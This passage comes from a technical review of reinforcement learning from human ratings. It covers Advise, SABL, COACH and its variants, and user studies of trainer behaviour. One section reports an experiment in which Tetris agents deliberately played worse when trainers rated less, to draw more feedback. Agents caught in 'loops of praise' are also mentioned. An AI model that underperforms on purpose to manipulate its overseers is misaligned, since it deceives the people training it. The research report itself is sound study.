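An agent can estimate C as it goes along. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, do this by alternating between two steps. The agent uses its current estimate of C, together with what it has learned from the environment reward, to work out the probability p that an action is right. It then updates C to the share of ratings that agree with that judgement:

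C = (p × good + (1 − p) × bad) / (good + bad)

If the robot gives an action a 90% chance of being right and the trainer has rated it good once and bad three times, the new estimate is (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) / 4 = 0.3. The method then averages these estimates over many states and actions.

A trainer with an accuracy of 0.3 is as informative as one with an accuracy of 0.7, because the formula reverses the meaning of every rating when accuracy is below 0.5. Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers in Pac-Man with accuracies from 0.2 to 0.9, and the estimated accuracies converged on the true values. Agents that assumed an accuracy of 0.8 for every trainer learned less well. All of this relies on an environment reward, which gives the agent evidence besides the ratings.

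*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) addresses another weakness of Advise, its need for many ratings before it makes much difference. After each episode, the agent asks for ratings only of the actions it is least sure about. In simulations, this sped up learning in most tasks, and the method controlled blood glucose better than the methods it was compared with in a simulator of type 1 diabetes.

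Counting ratings works only if the agent returns to the same state. A robot arm whose joints can take any angle almost never does. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replace the counts with a neural network that predicts y, the probability that an action is right. After a "good" rating, the network's loss is

−ln[yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)]

With C at 0.75, a network that was certain an action was wrong has a loss of 1.4 when a person rates the action right. An ordinary loss, which treats every label as true, would be infinite. The agent therefore doesn't overreact to a single surprising rating.

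Wei and colleagues compared this method with a hybrid of TAMER and reinforcement learning on a simulated arm. They averaged the results over 100 random settings because tuning settings with real trainers is impractical. With flawless ratings, their method clearly beat both the hybrid and an agent without ratings. At 75% correct, the differences were too small to be conclusive. At 60%, neither method helped, and the hybrid did significantly worse than the agent without ratings.

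*Reinforcement learning with human advice*, a 2020 survey, concludes that methods that act on the policy generally outperform those that act on rewards or values, but much of the evidence comes from scripted trainers. Even when an agent uses ratings well, another form of feedback can be more convenient. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an experiment with real users in which Krening and Feigh compared Advise-style ratings with advice that names an action to take. The action advice took less training time, produced better agents and gave users a better experience.

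### When silence carries a message

Advise, like the original TAMER, learns nothing from silence. Scoring silence as 0 is no better, as Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014) point out in *Learning Something from Nothing*. A 0 is better than a −1 but worse than a +1, so it is unclear whether the agent should carry on or try something else. The correct conclusion depends on the trainer. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and withhold them otherwise, so their silence means "wrong". A supervisor who comments only on mistakes is silent when things go well.

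Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model the trainer's feedback in two steps. The trainer first judges whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ+ if they judged the action right and μ− if they judged it wrong.

Consider a trainer who errs 10% of the time, is silent after 10% of the actions that seem right and is silent after 90% of those that seem wrong. A right action meets silence either because the trainer judged it correctly and said nothing, or because the trainer misjudged it and said nothing:

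0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

For a wrong action the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The full set of responses is as follows.

| Response | After a right action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| bad | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| silence | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Starting from even odds, one silence lowers the probability that an action is right to 0.18, an explicit "bad" rating to 0.1, and two silences to below 0.05. Changing the silence rates affects only how silence is interpreted. A "good" rating still favours "right" by 9 to 1, as it would in Advise with C at 0.9.

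This model also shows how to interpret the empty row in the robot's record. If the robot has never turned right, the row contains no evidence. If it has turned right three times in front of this trainer and received no rating, the probability that turning right is correct drops to 0.01. With a trainer who has the opposite habits, the same three silences would raise the probability to 0.99. With one who is equally likely to stay silent after correct and incorrect actions, it would stay at 0.5.

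Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on the model. SABL, short for strategy-aware Bayesian learning, needs the designer to supply the silence rates. It keeps a probability for each possible right action, updates it after every response or silence, and takes the most probable action. I-SABL, where the "I" stands for "inferring", estimates the silence rates during training. Explicit ratings first establish the right action in some situations, and the agent can then check whether the trainer tends to go quiet after right actions or wrong ones. In each situation, it picks the action with the highest score on

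α × (good − bad) + β × silences

where α is positive and β is positive or negative depending on what silence appears to mean.

### How trainers used silence

In two studies, volunteers trained a cartoon dog to chase off rats that appeared from 12 positions around the screen, one every two seconds. For each session, Loftin and colleagues calculated how often the trainer responded to right moves and how often to wrong moves, and classified the trainer's strategy by whether each rate was above half.

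| Strategy | Usually responds to right moves | Usually responds to wrong moves | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | yes | yes | 93 |
| Reward-focused | yes | no | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | no | yes | 6 |
| Inactive | no | no | 3 |

So in more than half the sessions, silence usually meant "wrong". But Loftin and colleagues recruited partly from dog-training forums, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. Among paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused. Drawing the learner as a robot instead of a dog made no significant difference.

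In 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer used the same strategy in both halves. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. One participant reported ignoring mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punishing them once it had "learned". Neither algorithm allows for such a change. The trainers' error rates, about 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies, were lower than those used in many simulations, though the task was very easy to judge.

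The first volunteer study compared SABL with two algorithms that average ratings as numbers, one ignoring silence and the other scoring it as 0. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two. Learning from silence cannot explain this advantage, because SABL was set to assume a balanced trainer, whose silence carries no information. The second study isolated the benefit of learning from silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, although only 26 people completed a session. The two algorithms did equally well until the dog had mastered three-quarters of the positions, perhaps because I-SABL first needs explicit ratings to find out what the trainer's silence means.

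The savings are clearer in experiments with simulated trainers, where an agent in a 15×15 grid had to work out which of 192 possible tasks the trainer was teaching.

| Trainer | Learner | Steps needed | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | I-SABL | 44 | 39 |
| | SABL, silence ignored | 47 | 41 |
| Reward-focused | I-SABL | 69 | 54 |
| | SABL, silence ignored | 153 | 71 |
| Punishment-focused | I-SABL | 76 | 15 |
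| | SABL, silence ignored | 191 | 37 |

With a punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL needed 60% fewer ratings. Such a trainer gives fewer ratings as the agent improves, and I-SABL treats the growing silence as evidence that the agent is acting correctly. With a reward-focused trainer, it needed less than half the steps but only about a quarter fewer ratings, and the difference in ratings could be due to chance. Assuming the wrong strategy is far worse than ignoring silence. When SABL assumed a punishment-focused trainer but had a reward-focused one, or the reverse, it failed to learn the task in most runs.

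### Twenty-six people against a script

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested Advise with human ratings in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). Twenty-six volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move, so there was little doubt which move a rating referred to. A scripted trainer rated the same videos by comparing each move with a single policy that always won. The researchers then gave each set of ratings to a Q-learning agent, with C set to 0.7, and measured its average score over 1,000 games.

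| Source of ratings | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Scripted trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers' ratings improved the score by twice as much as the script's on the first board and by three times as much on the second. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the script to do better. It did worse because it marked down winning moves that differed from its own policy, whereas people accepted several ways to win. The result shows that people can give Advise good data, but a script that accepted every winning move might well have done better than the volunteers.

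The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. Telling them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval made their ratings less useful, while telling them that it would take silence as criticism made almost no difference. Everyone had already rated the videos once without such instructions, so tiredness might have contributed to the drop, but it would have affected both groups.

In a separate analysis, Cederborg and colleagues kept the ratings the same and changed how the agent interpreted silence. Counting it as "good" gave the best results, even for people who had been told that it meant "bad". This seems to contradict the dog-training sessions, where silence usually followed mistakes, but silence may have looked like approval simply because most of the moves in the videos were decent. The researchers had played the games themselves, and their moves were much better than random. An agent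 that counted every move as good, whatever the volunteers thought of it, also did better than one that counted every move as bad.

### Supervisors who only step in

The same problem arises when a person supervises a robot and takes over the controls if something goes wrong. A takeover amounts to a "bad" rating, and the supervisor is silent the rest of the time. According to *MILE* (2025), one earlier method gives a negative reward at each takeover and zero everywhere else. *MILE* instead models the supervisor's decision whether to take over, assuming that people step in when they expect the robot to fail, and uses that model to train the policy.

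Even when a supervisor is perfectly attentive, their silence doesn't identify a single right policy. In an example from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a craft learning to land can avoid takeovers either by landing well or by staying away from the ground. The paper proposes treating the absence of takeovers as a constraint that many policies satisfy, and choosing among those policies using the robot's earlier policy and the takeovers themselves.

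Real supervisors are less exact. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and they tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their silence was therefore evidence that the robot was making progress, which is weaker than evidence that it had chosen the right action. Their corrections were also unreliable. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case.

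## Ratings that depend on how the agent already behaves

TAMER, Advise and SABL assume that a trainer's rating of an action depends on the action and the state, but not on what the agent usually does in that state. A dog trainer who clicks for a slight head turn on the first day and ignores it a week later breaks that assumption. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether ordinary people's ratings also depend on the agent's usual behaviour.

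### The same step after different histories

The participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, had to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with labels for a mild electric shock, scolding, "do nothing" (at 0), praise and treats.

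Each participant trained the dog for three runs. In the first two, the dog's behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog followed the "alright" route, whatever ratings it had received, so all three groups rated the same first step.

| Dog in the first two runs | Third run by comparison | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | better | 9.8 | 24 |
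| alright | the same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| good | worse | −10.8 | −18 |

The first group's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Tiredness can't easily explain why one group praised a step that the others punished, though it could explain the earlier observation that trainers rate less often as an agent improves.

So the ratings did depend on the dog's past behaviour, but they did not match the advantage exactly. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of 0, yet participants punished the dog that had not changed at least as much as the dog that had got worse. They may have been comparing the dog with the ideal route as well as with its own past. The experiment was not designed to show whether another quantity would fit the ratings better.

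### Three habits of animal trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues also argue for the advantage because it reproduces three techniques that trainers learn from textbooks on behaviour. The example of the robot at the junction illustrates all three. The middle column is for a robot that goes left, forward and right with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so V = 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 8.1 = 7.02.

| Action | Advantage if the robot always goes left | Advantage at 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Advantage if it always goes forward |
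|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | −7.02 | −9 |
| forward | 9 | 1.98 | 0 |
| right | 8.1 | 1.08 | −0.9 |

Praise for going forward shrinks from 9 to 0 as the robot adopts the habit. Trainers who let their praise fade this way save effort and don't need to announce when training is over. The advantage also varies in size, so it corresponds to graded feedback, in which a big improvement gets more praise than a small one. The learner can use this difference to identify which changes matter most.

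The bottom row corresponds to step-by-step shaping, in which the trainer first praises the robot for turning right, then criticises it for doing so as it improves. MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' method of the same name.

### The COACH update

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", puts ratings directly into a standard reinforcement learning formula. (An unrelated method with the same acronym learns from corrections that tell the agent in which direction to change its action.)

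Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the agent's policy, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. A known theorem says that the expected return rises fastest in the direction given by the average of

∇log π(a|s) × Q(s, a)

over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) leaves this average unchanged. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and the gradients average out to zero within each state. The advantage can therefore replace Q.

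In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and a second component, the critic, estimates the advantage from environment rewards. COACH has no such component. The trainer is the critic, and the rating f takes the place of the advantage:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇log π(a|s)

If the ratings equal the advantages on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. The trainer doesn't have to get the zero point right, because adding the same amount to the ratings of all actions in a state makes no difference on average.

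Suppose that the robot at the junction has one preference number for each action and picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^preference. The gradient is then 1 − π for the action it took and −π for each of the others. The robot goes forward, which had a probability of 0.6, and the trainer says "good". With α at 0.5, its preferences change as follows:

- forward: 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.2
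- left: 0.5 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.1
- right: 0.5 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.1

The new probability of going forward is 0.6e^0.2 / (0.6e^0.2 + 0.4e^−0.1) = 0.669. The next table compares this update with two others from the same starting point.

| Rating | Left | Forward | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Good" for forward | 0.165 | 0.669 | 0.165 |
| "Good" for right | 0.196 | 0.481 | 0.323 |
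| "Bad" for left | 0.115 | 0.695 | 0.190 |

A rating of an unusual action changes the policy more than a rating of a common one. The "good" rating for turning right also moves the robot away from its best action, moving forward, for the time being. This is harmless if the trainer later rates right turns differently, but if the trainer keeps praising them and doesn't rate moving forward, the robot will learn the longer route.

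Suppose the robot goes forward 99 times in 100 and the trainer stops praising it. In COACH, silence means f = 0, so the update is zero and the habit doesn't change, whereas it would fade in the version of TAMER that scores silence as 0. In TAMER, even faint praise can lower the forecast. If the forecast is 4 and the trainer gives a single +1, the error is −3. In COACH, any positive rating makes the rated action more likely.

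But a settled habit is also hard to break. If the agent goes forward with probability 0.99, a "bad" rating for going forward lowers the preference for that action by only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer can't see the agent's probabilities and has to estimate them by watching. A rating with only two levels gives at best the sign of the advantage, so at the junction "good" would stand for both 1.98 and 1.08. The convergence result covers an idealised trainer, and experiments have to show whether real ratings are close enough to the ideal.

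### Crediting earlier actions

The version for live training, Real-time COACH, makes two adjustments for timing. It assumes a fixed delay of d steps, so that a rating refers to what the agent was doing d steps ago. It also keeps an eligibility trace, e, which is a fading record of past gradients:

e ← λ × e + ∇log π(action taken d steps ago)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The decay rate λ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much behaviour each rating affects, from one action when λ is 0 to a long stretch when it is close to 1.

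A trainer sometimes wants to correct one movement and sometimes to reward a whole performance, so no single value of λ suits every rating. Real-time COACH therefore maintains several traces, and the choice of rating can determine which one it uses. On the robot described below, which acted about 30 times a second, an ordinary rating used λ = 0.95, which gives an action one second before the latest one a weight of 0.21. The strongest rating used λ = 0.9999, which gives an action from a minute earlier a weight of about 0.83.

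### Comparison with Q-learning and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared three algorithms in a simulated 8×5 grid, where the agent had to reach a far corner without crossing a row of forbidden squares. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score: +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden squares | Learned well | Sometimes failed to learn | Poor with no trace; reasonable but slower than Q-learning with λ = 0.9 |
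| Correctness: +1 for each best action, as well as the task score | Failed, caught in loops of praise | Learned fastest | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| Advantage over the agent's current policy | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor for about 10 episodes; 29% of runs never reached the goal | Learned best |

Each kind of feedback suits one of the algorithms by design. COACH worked with all three kinds once it had a trace, while each of the other algorithms failed badly with at least one. But the advantages in the bottom row were exact numbers calculated from the agent's own policy, which made that test more favourable than any a human trainer could provide.

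They then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose to move forward, move backward, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise or do nothing. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give ratings of −1, +1 or +4, and the delay d was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The trainer couldn't see what the robot perceived.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

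- following the ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- hiding, by backing away from a near ball and turning away from a distant one
- alternating between the ball and the cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time to check the result. For the last behaviour, the trainer borrowed a technique called lure training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single +4 for the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

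TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at the last two. After training with the cylinder, it had forgotten part of what it had learned about the ball, so it drifted off course instead of alternating. It couldn't learn from the lure because it had no way to reward a long history of actions.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed another test to show why TAMER forgets. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it one ordinary reward for this, and it drove off. The reward was smaller than the robot's forecast, so the forecast for staying still fell below the one for moving forward.

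The TurtleBot study demonstrates what is possible with a skilled trainer. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used graded and diminishing praise, and there were no performance scores. The algorithm also differed slightly from the formula above, since it changed the action preferences directly to make the robot respond faster.

### Deep COACH

Like the original TAMER, COACH used a linear model and image features chosen by its designers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, which replaces the linear model with a neural network that works from pixels. Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH learns to compress images before training starts and learns from stored ratings repeatedly. It learns the compression from 10,000 screenshots. It stores each rating with the window of up to ten steps of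 behaviour that led to it, and computes a trace for each window.

An extra term in the update rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities close to even. If no action is much more likely than the others, one or two ratings can change which action is most likely, and the trainer sees the effect at once. Without this term, an agent can end up like the robot with an action probability of 0.99.

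Stored ratings raise a difficulty specific to COACH. The policy has changed since the trainer gave them, so Deep COACH multiplies each stored gradient by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. If the robot turned right when the probability was 0.2 and would now do so with probability 0.4, the old turn counts double. This corrects only for how often the agent takes the action. Deep COACH still uses the stored "good" even if the trainer would now call the same turn bad.

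Arumugam and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in the video game Minecraft, with two of the researchers as trainers. In the first, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. Both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER reached it consistently after a few episodes, though Deep TAMER needed many more ratings early on before its behaviour changed at all. The original COACH, using the same compressed images, often failed to reach the block and occasionally got stuck repeating a single action, whatever feedback it received.

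The second task was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned to do this and almost always recovered from its occasional lapses. Deep TAMER circled slowly and stopped often. In some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered, and it could get stuck turning left and right in place. The original COACH showed no regular pattern.

Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 ratings and 10 to 15 minutes of training per task. Most of the early ratings were negative, and the trainers gave fewer as the agent improved. That decline fits the theory that ratings depend on how the agent already behaves, but the trainers knew the theory, which may have affected their ratings. The results also come from only five trials of the first task and three of the second. Arumugam and colleagues left testing with inexperienced trainers to future work.

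### When ratings are not advantages

Some trainers may not compare an agent with its past. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses COACH under three kinds of feedback. In reward feedback, the trainer reports the immediate reward for each step. In policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action matches a target policy and 0 if it doesn't. In advantage feedback, the trainer rates the action relative to the agent's current policy.

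In their abstract, they describe COACH as potentially sub-optimal under all three types of feedback, but their detailed argument supports this only for reward and policy feedback. In those two cases, they conclude that COACH converges but may settle on a poor policy. For advantage feedback, they accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that it should converge.

COACH ignores the discount factor γ, so it treats later rewards as worth as much as immediate ones. In Shah and colleagues' example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right for 10 followed by nothing. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is more than 10 only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH favours left at any γ. At the robot's junction, both routes end with the same 10 points, so an agent that ignores the discount has no reason to choose the shorter one.

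The decay rate λ can't fully replace the discount factor γ. The decay rate reduces the credit an early action gets for a late reward, but the discount factor should also reduce the weight of updates late in an episode. COACH gives an update at the tenth step the same weight as one at the start.

Their variant, E-COACH (for "episodic COACH"), counts the steps t since the episode began and multiplies each update by γ^t. Its trace doesn't decay:

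e ← e + ∇log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α × γ^t × f × e

Shah and colleagues prove that this method converges under all three kinds of feedback. With reward feedback, the updates for each action add up to its gradient times the discounted sum of rewards from that point on, which is a sample of Q, as in a standard policy-gradient algorithm. With advantage feedback, the ratings of later actions average out to zero, so on average only an action's own rating affects its update.

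The proof for policy feedback treats the ones and zeros as rewards. The target policy receives a 1 at every step, so no other policy can receive more. The proof holds only if the ratings never stop. If they stop when the robot docks, E-COACH can fall into the same loop of praise as a far-sighted version of TAMER. COACH without a trace avoids the loop because backing up gets no credit for the praise that comes after it.

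Even where the proofs apply, E-COACH may end at a local optimum or at a saddle point, where the updates average out to zero although better policies are nearby. In a simulated 10×10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with reward feedback and had some difficulty with advantage feedback. A program generated the feedback, and Shah and colleagues note that people rarely give reward feedback.

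### Later work

Bahrpeyma ranks COACH's guarantee above TAMER's because COACH's rests on a proof. That proof does not cover a trainer who makes mistakes. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, measured how much wrong ratings hurt Deep COACH, using a scripted trainer on three simulated tasks. With unlimited ratings, the agent could still learn to balance a pole when 40% of them were wrong, though slowly. With a limited number, its performance deteriorated, and it lost what it had already learned.

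Their remedy is a classifier that learns from a few dozen clean ratings to predict the trainer's ratings. The agent keeps the ratings that match its predictions and reverses the most suspicious ones. With this filter, the agent learned all three tasks when 30% of the ratings were wrong. At 40%, it still beat Deep COACH, but it was unstable at balancing the pole and did not meet the success standard for landing a spacecraft.

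The filter relies on each action in each state having one correct rating. This is hard to reconcile with the idea behind COACH, that ratings depend on how the agent currently behaves. If a trainer first rates right turns as good and later rates them as bad, the classifier may reverse the later ratings. Li and colleagues did not test the method with people.

Other researchers have changed the form of the rating. *GUIDE* (2024) describes COACH as a response to the inconsistency of human ratings, and replaces separate button presses with a continuous signal that the trainer adjusts while watching. It also trains a model to imitate the trainer's feedback, so the agent can keep learning after the trainer leaves. Its evaluation involved 50 people, compared with two trainers for Deep COACH.

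The advantage has become a common way to interpret comparisons. *PAWS* (2026) fits an advantage function to people's choices between short clips and uses it to train the policy. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) addresses a problem like that of Deep COACH's stored ratings. Some methods interpret every clip as if the best possible policy had produced it, which leads to wrong conclusions when a weaker policy did. The paper proposes recording which policy produced each clip.

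How much raters need to know is still disputed. *SP3O* (2026) objects that judging by advantage requires them to understand everything that could happen in the environment. Its own model requires them to understand only what happens under the policy they are judging, which they can learn by watching the agent.

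## How people rate in practice

The methods described so far assume that a rating is about something the agent has already done, and most also assume that "good" and "bad" ratings are equally reliable. User studies have found that people often don't rate this way, even after reading instructions that explain what a rating means.

### Rating actions before they happen

In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, 18 people taught an agent, Sophie, to bake a cake. Trainers dragged the mouse up or down to send a message on a continuous scale from −1 to +1. They could click on an object first to make the message about that object. The instructions described the messages as feedback and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

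Many participants tried to guide Sophie's next action anyway. For eight people, fewer than half of the object messages concerned the object Sophie had used last. The clearest cases involved the bowl and the baking tray. No step of the recipe puts an empty bowl back on the shelf, so praise for one that is still there can't be a rating of a past action and must mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 participants gave praise of this kind. Being able to click on objects probably encouraged it, and some participants said afterwards that they had never understood what object messages were for.

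The learning algorithm applied every message to what Sophie had just done. If a person gave a "good" at the junction to send the robot forward, the algorithm would reinforce whatever the robot had done before it got there. TAMER has the same problem because it divides the credit for a rating among past actions only.

One remedy is to give people another way to say what they want. In follow-up studies, Thomaz and Breazeal let trainers guide the agent's next action separately from rating its last one, and the agent learned better. Adding a button for encouragement also made people less likely to use ratings for that purpose. However, guided learners tend to develop a narrower range of skills. Another remedy is to change the algorithm instead of the interface, so that it can learn from ratings aimed at actions the agent is about to take.

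### More praise than criticism

On average, 69.8% of the messages in the kitchen were positive. Most participants gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so good performance does not explain the imbalance. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that people may have wanted to motivate the agent, or that they gave up on criticism because it seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to a single bad rating. Thomaz and Breazeal later had the agent undo its last action after criticism, where it could, so that people would see a response.

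Other studies have found the same surplus of positive ratings. In an experiment described below, ten people rated a Mountain Car agent, and 66% of their ratings were positive, with no individual below 57%. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How Humans Teach Agents*, found more praise than punishment in every group of Tetris trainers. One group believed it was critiquing a recording, so a wish to motivate the agent is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

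Besides trapping far-sighted agents in loops, too much praise causes problems for short-sighted ones such as TAMER. If the robot gets mild praise for turning right, its predicted rating for that action stays above 0, which is its prediction for any action it hasn't tried. It may therefore never try going forward.

Advise has a different problem, because it uses one number, C, for the reliability of both verdicts. Suppose a generous trainer says "good" after 95% of right actions and 40% of wrong ones. A "good" from this trainer should multiply the odds that an action is right by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, and a "bad" should divide them by 0.60 / 0.05, which is 12. If half of the rated actions are right, the trainer is correct 77.5% of the time. Advise would then multiply or divide the odds by 0.775 / 0.225, or about 3.4, which gives too much weight to the praise and far too little to the criticism.

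A robot's appearance may affect how generously people rate it. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm picking up a soft toy and putting it in a goal area. A tablet on the robot displayed either a "cute" face, with large eyes set low, or a plainer one, with small eyes set high. Each participant watched four recordings per face, two of them failures, and pressed one key for praise and another for criticism.

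| | Cute face | Plain face |
|---|---|---|
| Cuteness, out of 5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Positive ratings per negative rating | 2.65 | 1.71 |

The difference in praise was not statistically significant (p = 0.061 on a one-sided test), and participants varied widely. The study is too small to settle the question. It again shows that people praise generously when half of what they see is failure. Some encouraged both robots or said the robot was "trying his best".

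### How often people rate

An environment reward arrives after every action throughout training, but people give fewer ratings as training goes on. Cobot's users rated less as the months went by, and most of the first Tetris trainers had stopped rating by the end of the fifth game. Some early methods included a drift parameter to allow for this decline.

Thomaz and Breazeal's participants rated more often over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected a decline here too. Participants sent 0.77 messages per action on average, and many eventually reached about one per action. In interviews, they said they had started to rate more once they realised their feedback was working, even though the agent did not respond at once. The kitchen sessions were also short, and participants' pay depended on the cake, so they had less reason to lose interest than Cobot's users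 did. The rise does not suit Q-learning either, because early rewards help it more than late ones.

Knox and colleagues ran two experiments on what affects how often people give feedback, both with students training TAMER agents to play Tetris. In the first, 27 people knew that they were teaching, and 30 believed that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning. The two groups rated about equally often and produced equally good agents. For both measures, the data made "no difference" more than four times as probable as a difference. Some of the researchers had predicted that people who knew they were teaching would give less feedback once the agent was playing reasonably well, and that trainers might have to be fooled into giving enough.

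The second experiment tested whether an agent can get more ratings by playing badly. The agent kept a running measure of how often its trainer had been rating recent moves:

frequency = a / b, where a ← 0.2a + (1 if the trainer rated the move, otherwise 0) and b ← 0.2b + 1

The measure reacts very quickly. For a trainer who has rated every move, it is 1, and a single unrated move brings it down to 0.2. The lower it fell, the more likely the agent was to choose a move that it expected the trainer to dislike. There were three groups:

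- 19 people trained an ordinary agent, which always took the move with the best forecast.
- 30 people trained an agent that played worse when they rated less.
- 30 people trained an agent that played worse when somebody in the second group rated less, so its lapses had nothing to do with their own ratings.

Across all 79 people, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they rated. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines, reasoning that nobody can notice an agent misbehaving if it always plays badly. The ten remaining people whose agents reacted to them rated more often than the 16 with ordinary agents, but the difference was marginal (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues conclude from this thin evidence that misbehaviour increases feedback.

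Even if misbehaviour does draw more ratings, the extra ratings didn't help the agents learn. In the full sample, the ordinary agents learned significantly better than both kinds of misbehaving agent. Knox and colleagues suggest that ratings of bad moves help an agent tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, but it needs to know which of the best few to choose. Frustrated trainers may also have rated less carefully.

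Rewording the instructions, a much simpler change, had a clearer effect on how often people gave ratings. In the first experiment, the instructions told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In the second, they said to press a key if people felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent, and the baseline rate of rating fell. SABL and I-SABL, which interpret silence, assume that a trainer's silence rates stay the same throughout training. Evidently, those rates can change with the wording of the instructions and as a trainer comes to believe that the ratings work.

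### Rating compared with giving advice

People may keep helping an agent for longer if they can tell it what to do. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, asked 20 students with no experience of machine learning to help an agent in Mountain Car. Ten rated the agent's last action as good or bad, and ten recommended accelerating left or right. All of them had already been told the best strategy. They had half a second per step to press a key, but could adjust this time. They stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they were tired of the task.

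| Measure | Advisers compared with raters | p |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the person gave input | more than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with input | almost twice as high | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of the input | about twice as high | below 0.001 |

Bignold and colleagues count all three differences as significant, but they set their threshold at 0.1146, which is the p-value of another of their comparisons. The second difference would not be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in accuracy is clear, although it may reflect timing more than judgement. In Mountain Car, the best action is usually the same from one step to the next, so "accelerate left" is still good advice if it arrives a step late. A late rating of "bad" is applied to a different action, which an untrained agent has chosen more or less at random. The accuracy of ratings varied across the task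 with no obvious pattern, while the mistakes in the advice were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes.

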